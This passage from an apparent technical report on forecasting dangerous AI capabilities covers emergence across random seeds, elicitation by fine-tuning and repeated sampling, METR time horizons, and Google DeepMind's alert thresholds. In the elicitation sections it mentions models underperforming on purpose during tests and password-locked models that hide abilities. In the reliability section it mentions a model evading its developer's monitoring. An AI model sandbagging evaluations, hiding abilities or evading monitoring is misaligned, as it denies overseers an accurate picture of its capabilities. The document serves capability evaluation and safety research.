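Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. This counts against both the idea that smooth scoring always removes the leap and the idea that a leap marks the size at which a skill first becomes learnable.

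They could not afford to train large language models many times, so they took the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with only 10%.

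The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but not in the general training loss, so a developer watching only the general loss would not see them. However, the experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than about answer format. The copies scoring near zero had failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers at all, and guessing gives 25%, so much of the difference between the groups is whether a copy had learned to pick an option.

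Making a model larger does not always improve an individual copy. In a test of English grammar, models with three layers clustered around 70%. With six layers, most copies scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned a simpler rule that fit the training examples but failed on the test. In a counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the models became wider, because the share of successful copies did the same. The successful copies kept improving throughout. A developer who tested only one model of each size could easily conclude that scaling had removed the ability.

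### Ten seeds at five sizes

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, from June 2026, looked for the same variation in models trained on ordinary text. It used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten seeds for each size. In the main test, a model reads a string of tokens twice, the second time without the last token, and passes if the token it predicts as most likely to come next is the missing one.

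All ten copies passed by the end of training at both 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some copies passed and others never did. Among the copies that passed, larger models acquired the ability sooner on average, though the timing also varied with the seed.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The test is also lenient because it uses a single prompt, and the date varies by prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, they listed only seven of the ten seeds as passing with every prompt.

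The definition is strict in the way Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, because a token either ranks first or does not. But the probability of the right token, which is a continuous measure, also stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1% of training. An average over many prompts would look smoother, because the jump comes at a different point in training for each prompt. Sharp changes in single skills may add up in this way to the smooth curves that developers see for overall loss.

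The researchers link the jump to attention patterns. As in induction, some heads have to find the previous token and others have to find the place to copy from. The researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. This change alone recovered most of the improvement. They chose the heads with the largest effect on the same prompt, which probably inflates the result, but it is still good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked these patterns.

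Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why models find such a pattern either completely or not at all. In one task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule is equally simple for rows of any length, but with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the models began to learn within about 100 steps. More attention heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a larger model has more chances to find the pattern. They caution that the Pythia tests cover only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

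### What one failure can show

When a model fails a test, the developer learns that this copy cannot do the task with the prompts and scoring used, but learns much less about other copies of the same size. After one failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such copies that would succeed is still 95%. Ten failures out of ten lower the limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 failures out of 59, as with the blocked runs in the previous section. This uncertainty matters little when deciding whether to release the copy that failed, but it matters a lot when forecasting the next training run.

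A model's failure at a task does not show that a larger model will also fail. In the Word in Context test, for example, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 still scored at chance with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which has the same general design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

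Small models can give better evidence if the developer trains several copies of each and looks at the best one instead of the typical one. Partial-credit scores also help, as does fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability at a smaller size. One clear success in a small copy is a reason to expect the ability in a larger model, though the counting task shows that this expectation can be wrong. Failures offer little reassurance if the developer trained only a few copies.

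Nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times, so it is unknown how much luck matters at that scale. On the Pythia repetition test, the differences in final success had disappeared by 160 million parameters, and large models may well be equally reliable on tasks that are easy for their size. But a developer worried about a new dangerous capability is testing at the edge of what the model can do, where Zhao and colleagues' results suggest copies are most likely to differ.

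## Elicitation: what fine-tuning and repeated sampling reveal

A small model that scores at chance may rise above it after fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning this takes can help forecast how larger models will perform without it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, the smallest model stayed at or near the floor on all four tests, while the two larger ones rose above it during training. With fine-tuning, the rise began in weaker models, and with more fine-tuning data it began in weaker models still.

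These models and tests are outdated, but a developer watching for a new dangerous capability still has the problem that every model so far fails.

### A forecast from failing models

The method has five steps:

1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model and measure the pretraining loss of each, meaning its average error in predicting ordinary text. A lower loss means a stronger model. OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had similar test scores at the same loss, so checkpoints of one small model can stand in for a series of models.
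2. Fine-tune each checkpoint several times, on amounts of data ranging from the full training set down to a few hundred examples, and test every copy.
3. Describe the scores for each amount of data D by a flat line that bends into a slope: score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope, and E(D) is the loss at which the score leaves the floor.
4. Describe how the bend moves with the amount of data: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. A computer fits all the constants at once.
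5. Set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. E(D) is then the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

An example with invented constants shows how far the last step extrapolates. If k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, the bend comes at a loss of 2.28 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.06 with 250, and 1.84 with a five-example prompt. The researchers could observe the bend only between 2.28 and 2.06, so the forecast extends the curve by another 0.22, as much as the whole observed range.

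Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true bend, which they located using the two larger models. To test how early the method works, they repeated the fit without the latest checkpoints. The lead in the table compares the training compute of the strongest checkpoint in a successful fit with that of the first model past the bend.

| Test | Error, all checkpoints (nats) | Error without the last one | Error without the last three | Longest lead |
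|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.664 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.110 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.026 | 2.217 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 1.9 times |

The longest lead is about two doublings of computing power. That would cover only the interval between tests in the first section's example, leaving nothing for the rest of the safety buffer. The GSM8K figure also reflects a little luck, since it comes from a fit that succeeded without the last four checkpoints, although the fit without the last three had narrowly failed.

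The tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the same difference in loss separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one, which took about 2.6 times as much computing power to train. Most of the errors with all checkpoints were much smaller than this, but a developer making a real forecast would have no larger models to check it against. The method's own uncertainty estimate can't reliably replace that check. For CommonsenseQA without the last checkpoint, the middle 90% of the estimated errors ran from 0.86 to 1.80 nats, so the range of forecasts excluded the right answer. Changing the random sample of fine-tuning data moved the error on the same test from 0.035 to 1.557.

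Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that models in the same family would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different method of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

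All these forecasts concern models that users can only prompt. Anyone who can fine-tune a model gets the ability earlier, at the point where the fine-tuned curve bends for the data they have. For a model with public weights, the relevant curve is therefore the fine-tuned one, because the few-shot forecast places onset too late.

### One success in 200 tries

Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged and gives it more tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

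chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 1,000. It crosses a 50% threshold at 139 tries, so the same model is below that threshold in a test that allows 100 tries and far above it in one that allows 1,000.

This assumes that somebody can recognise the success. A program that breaks into a test server proves itself, but a proposed recipe for a toxin does not. Without any way to tell good answers from bad, 1,000 tries are worth no more than one, because the user still has to pick an answer at random. An imperfect check lies in between. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability

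0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 33%

and a larger budget doesn't improve this. To reach 50%, the check may accept no more than about one wrong answer in 200. A test that gives credit for any success in k tries therefore measures the danger only where the misuser's check is about as good as the tester's.

The formula also needs the success rate on one task, not an average over many. If a model succeeds 5% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its average is 0.5%, but it will solve only a tenth of them even with unlimited tries.

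A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs more tries than the attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, the tester has to see 433 failures in a row. At these thresholds, the tester needs about 4.3 times as many tries as the attacker, however many the attacker has, provided the tester uses the attacker's methods.

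A single long run sometimes uses a token budget better than many short tries. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two on four benchmarks, using up to 100 million tokens. It measures quality on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent tries gains exactly 400 points, because the odds are ten to one that the best attempt is in the larger batch. Lengthening a run at first gained more than this for the same increase in tokens, and later gained less. The crossover point varied with the system and the task, so a tester who only lengthens runs, or only adds more of them, can miss what a mixture of the two would find.

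### Gaps measured in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much larger token budgets improve models' success on cyber tasks. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and summarised their earlier work to stay within their memory limits. They solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

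Such runs cost about $10 on average at 50 million tokens, and none reached $60. At $10 a run, a task that the model solves once in 200 tries costs about $2,000 per success, which many criminals could afford. Testers have to spend much more because they repeat the runs over many tasks and models.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five times on every task in each of two conditions. The models could resubmit answers in both conditions. In one, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

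| Benchmark | Increase over a typical budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 78-fold | 11.9 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10-fold | 11.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.4-fold | 1.3 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 1.9-fold | 0.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
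| HealthBench (medical advice) | 625-fold | 0.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the starting budget is 1 million tokens. An elicitation gap therefore means little unless the tester states both the starting and increased budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a 625-fold increase had almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

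Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model has no tools for checking its answers. Even the scores in the last column overstate how well a user who cannot recognise a correct answer would do, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the final submission, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench the models often replaced a better answer with a worse one.

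Capabilities also appear earlier when models are tested with a larger token budget. *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% time horizons on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, tests with the smaller budget would first show a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after tests with the larger one.

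The delay may be growing. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Even the larger budget is sometimes too small. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the scores of seven models on two simulated networks kept rising with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On one of the simulated networks, however, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens, the oldest because it was too weak to go further and the newest because it already completed most of the steps.

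Training can also widen or narrow the gap. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to practice problems, with a cap on the length of each answer. The trained models beat the originals by 12 to 47 percentage points at that cap, but fell 17 to 35 points behind at the largest budgets tested. A developer who tests only the final version, or only at the training cap, could therefore miss the original's stronger performance at larger budgets. This matters most when both versions are public or when someone could steal the earlier one.

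### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Unlike repeated sampling, fine-tuning can add new knowledge to a model. If 50 examples bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model on 50 such examples has access to it, but if it takes 10,000 examples written by specialists, someone who has those examples may not need the model. Snell and colleagues leave open whether their fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or sped up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

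Their own evidence is mixed. On MMLU, a very restricted kind of fine-tuning moved the bend about as far as unrestricted fine-tuning. It allowed each block of weights to change only by the product of two lists of numbers, which for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights means 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This suggests the model needed little new information. But the bend hardly moved when they put five examples in the prompt instead of none, or when they trained an artificial prefix to the prompt without changing the weights. If the model had needed only the right prompt, at least one of these should have moved the bend more, although much longer prompts might have worked.

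*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how few parameters fine-tuning needs to change by training only a small, randomly chosen set. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Because so few parameters can store few new facts, these results are strong evidence that the models already had most of what they needed for those tasks.

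Counting parameters gives only a rough limit on what a model could have learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much it did learn:

excess description length = the sum over all training examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start out guessing on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and fine-tuning eventually lowers the loss on new questions to 0.2 bits for both. The information each model takes in can be measured by adding up its loss above 0.2 bits on each example along the way. If the first model's loss stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, the sum is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If the second model's loss falls in a straight line over 5,000 examples, the average excess is 0.9 bits and the sum is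 4,500 bits, or 250 times as much. With random labels, training doesn't help on new questions and the expected sum is zero, so researchers can use random labels to check their measurements.

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies the measure to arithmetic, science questions, reading and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These experiments support the explanation better than a correlation between small datasets and quick gains would.

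A low figure still has more than one explanation. A model may learn the answer format from a few examples, which sharply raises its score without improving its ability to solve the problems. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss on the answer alone. The model may also have learned a new skill that is simple enough to describe in a few bits. The figure can also be low when fine-tuning teaches something important about a rare kind of question, because the measure averages over all questions.

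Transfer to new material helps separate these cases. Suppose a task covers 100 separate facts and each training example contains one of them at random. Seeing every fact at least once takes 519 examples on average. A model that learns only from these examples will fail on the facts it hasn't seen. If it can answer questions about facts outside those examples after training on only 50, it must have learned those facts earlier. The test works less well for skills that follow a general rule, because a model could learn the rule from 50 examples and apply it everywhere.

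The remaining approach uses control models whose abilities the researchers already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without it. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best, while putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well. Adjusting internal activations, which had worked on the small image generator described earlier, was ineffective.

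Such controls show how often a method misses an ability that is present, but they may make the methods look too good. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that researchers trained the hidden ability into these models deliberately, so it may be easier to elicit than one that a model picked up by accident. The opposite control is a model that definitely lacks the ability. If fine-tuning produces the same score in that model, it learned the ability from the fine-tuning data. The models trained without text on biological hazards, mentioned earlier as possible negatives for an internal alarm, would also suit this purpose.

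### Match the attacker or try everything

A tester could use the methods available to a plausible misuser or the strongest methods anyone has. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends eliciting to the level that suits the purpose of the test, which need not be the upper limit. One AI company's safety framework applies the same idea by basing its elicitation resources on those of the actors in its threat models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The reviewers wanted more detail about the resources the company assumes those actors have.

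There is a good argument for matching elicitation effort to what the expected misuser could manage. If the threat is a lone novice, a success that took a team of engineers and thousands of solved examples is little evidence of risk, and treating it as a warning would raise a false alarm. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* separates what a misuser needs into skill with elicitation methods, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A novice with plenty of money for repeated attempts may still lack the knowledge to recognise a correct answer.

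But nobody knows exactly what the attacker can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that estimates of what states can do are especially weak because the relevant information is secret. Once the weights are public, outsiders have the same access as the developer and can keep trying as tokens get cheaper. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. That is 2.3 to 4.3 doublings of compute, compared with the two assumed in the first section's example.

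The strongest elicitation methods are most clearly justified when the worry is a model acting by itself. For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, only the abilities that people can bring out matter, but an autonomous model might use abilities that no tester found. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test. Fine-tuning can help against this where people can supply correct answers to train on, but there are no such examples for abilities beyond those of any human.

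The European code of practice requires developers to match potential misusers' ability to elicit capabilities and to use at least state-of-the-art methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Requiring both seems sensible if the two results serve different purposes. The strongest result should determine whether an alert goes off, since the methods of today's best testers may be common by the time the next model arrives. The result that matches misusers' ability is more useful for deciding whether to release a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can limit fine-tuning and the number of tries. If the weights will be public, the strongest result should also determine whether to release the model.

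In either case, the tester has to describe the methods and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without these details, a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test set-up. Strong elicitation can also overstate an ability if the tester tunes the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the end. With 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. In the first section's example, a 50-question test failed to detect the elicited ability more than half the time, so a developer who needs an early warning needs tuning questions in addition to the ones in the test.

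## Reliability: METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks are a version of a measure that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper used a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. Models do short tasks more reliably than long ones, so a model's horizon is much shorter at 80% than at 50%. The two rates also give two fixed-threshold onsets for a task of a given length, the date when models first complete it 50% of the time and the later date when they first complete it 80% of the time.

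### From timed people to a curve

Version 1.1 of METR's test suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with an average of about five years' experience make timed attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks without reliable human times, which are 29% of the total according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

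METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that best match the passes and failures, with less weight on tasks that have many near-relatives in the suite. The horizon at any success rate p follows:

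horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, has an h of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to a note on modelling choices by METR (2026). The note's results also imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons give a β of about 0.6, which we can use in the formula to calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Horizon on the fitted curve |
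|---|---|
| 20% | about 120 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute |

The first and last rows are not measurements. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and it is implausible that Opus 4.6 becomes unreliable after one minute of work.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. These people are also new to the task, more like a contractor on the first day than an employee who knows the code. The figure holds only for this kind of work. In a note on the method's limitations for METR (2026), one of its main developers says that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

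### About a year between the two dates

If both horizons double at the same steady rate, the wait between the two onsets is

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about 10, or 3.4 doublings. Assuming equal rates is reasonable because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. The doubling time is less certain. METR (2026) gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 in its announcement of the 1.1 suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a newer figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

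The ratio also depends on how METR fits the curve. The table gives the delay for METR's standard fit and for two alternatives from the note on modelling choices, one that gives every model the same β and one that corrects for errors in the task lengths.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Delay at 89 days | Delay at 110 days | Delay at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11h 59m | 1h 10m | 300 days | 370 days | 440 days |
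| Same β for all models | 8h 20m | 1h 36m | 210 days | 260 days | 310 days |
| Corrected task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m | 230 days | 290 days | 340 days |

The standard fit gives a delay of about a year, but seven to eleven months may be more accurate. The single-β fit predicted results on unseen task families better than any other fit METR tried, which is a good reason to prefer its shorter delays.

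The wait would be shorter still if models had the same risk of failing in each minute that a task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on METR's data, examines this possibility. Success rates would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. The gap would be 1.6 doublings, or five to seven months.

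The newest models have longer 50% and 80% horizons. Faisal, again citing press reports, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratios in the first two rows of the table would put its 80% horizon between four and eight hours. The 80% horizon would then take another two to six months to reach 12 hours.

### Which success rate fits which danger

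An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a low success rate may be enough. But a 50% horizon doesn't by itself show how much retrying would help. If a model had a 50% chance of passing every task near its horizon, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it kept failing the failed third and had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed third, five attempts would raise success from 50% to only about 66%.

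Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Retrying still helps. A developer who wants to know how much should count the tasks that a model solves at least once, because that number can't be calculated from the horizon.

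Long unattended work needs a high success rate because one uncorrected mistake can ruin a whole project, just as one wrong token makes an answer wrong under exact-match scoring. According to the note on limitations, some work where errors are serious and hard to spot is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A model that had to evade its developer's monitoring over many steps would probably need similar reliability, since one visible failure could end the attempt.

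METR does not report time horizons at success rates as high as 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% horizon, because two parameters, h and β, determine the whole curve. METR demonstrated the effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Among the reasonable alternatives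 METR tried, the 50% horizon dropped by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%.

The 50% horizon therefore looks like the better alert threshold, because models cross it earlier and it depends somewhat less on the shape of the curve. A developer could treat the 80% crossing as the capability threshold and use the months between the two crossings as the safety buffer. But measurement error could use up most of that buffer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If the true horizon were 66 hours, the model would already be 2.5 doublings past the reported 12 hours, leaving less than one of the buffer's 3.4 doublings. Weak elicitation could use up the rest, since a larger token budget alone added 2.8 doublings to the 80% horizon in AISI's cyber tests. METR also publishes a horizon only once a model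 is public, so its chart cannot be used as a warning before release.

### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 few were left. The 1.1 suite raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the new suite nearly saturated.

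Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its page in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The upper end of the interval is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it reflects the fitted curve more than the model's observed performance. An alert threshold of 40 hours would have been useless here, because the test could not show whether Mythos Preview had crossed it. The 80% horizon was easier to estimate because it was well within the suite's range. The only available figure, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, is just over three hours.

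There are so few long tasks that individual ones can greatly affect the estimate. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. *How to game the METR plot* objects more broadly that developers train heavily on cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. It argues that these kinds of task filled the decisive range of the original suite, so getting one or two more right could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR largely concedes the point about training. In its note on limitations, it says that any task a program can grade can also serve as training material, and that it is hard to build graded tasks more realistic than the developers' own.

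The human times are another weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than its successful times suggest, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left failures out because people often gave up for unrelated reasons. METR's own correction for noisy task lengths instead lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about a third. Neither change affects the trend much, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version that ErnestScribbler ran.

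METR's main defence is that it has always cared more about the trend than about the exact horizon of any one model. That is fair for long-range forecasting, but a safety threshold depends on the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler estimates that if the human times were consistently off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date when a model crosses a threshold by three and a half to five months.

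Longer tasks may not follow the present pattern either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why difficulty should follow a straight line for tasks beyond 30 hours. If it stays flat over some range of those longer tasks, horizons will grow quickly across that range, and a delay calculated from the average doubling time will be too long.

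METR replaced the chart in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks allow the scale to measure somewhat stronger models, but no program can check the results.

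The sharpest recent criticism is Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or well over a year at any of the doubling times above. The criticism is partly of other people's extrapolations, and METR itself has reported that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. How much this matters depends on the dangerous capability. Breaking into a server has a clear test of success, so a horizon from cleanly scored tasks may be a fair guide to it. For the ability to choose what to research next, the same horizon would probably give a warning too early.

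## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A time horizon becomes a safety threshold only if a developer promises to act when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind has made such promises since 2024, based on its own tests of its Gemini models. Its alert for cyberattack capabilities went off in spring 2025 and again for several later models, so it is a rare example of an alert threshold in use.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the rules for alert thresholds. Version 3.1, from April, was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, uses the same kinds of levels.

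### From test to response plan

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities it would need. Version 3.1 has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, one for cyberattacks, one for manipulation and two for AI research. Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a level, and the process runs as follows:

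1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, staff run the early-warning evaluations. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that people are likely to give it in use.
2. They compare the results with the alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. If the model has reached the alert threshold, they assess how far it still is from the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and write a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, such as monitoring use and protecting the model's weights from theft.
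4. If the model has reached the critical level itself, Google can release it only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

Releases to a few trusted testers can skip the full assessment if the internal body accepts the risk.

A release triggers the full assessment, so there is no fixed interval between tests. For later versions of the same model, staff do a shorter check after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. They look at general benchmarks and sometimes run light versions of the early-warning evaluations. They repeat the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. Staff compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is sensible because ten small gains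 in a row could all pass as immaterial if each version were compared only with the one before.

Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one foundational training run. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon 15 days after *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to Argon. If Carbon and Argon share a foundational run, Carbon needs a full assessment only if it meets both conditions. Google describes Carbon as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, so it seems to meet at least the first.

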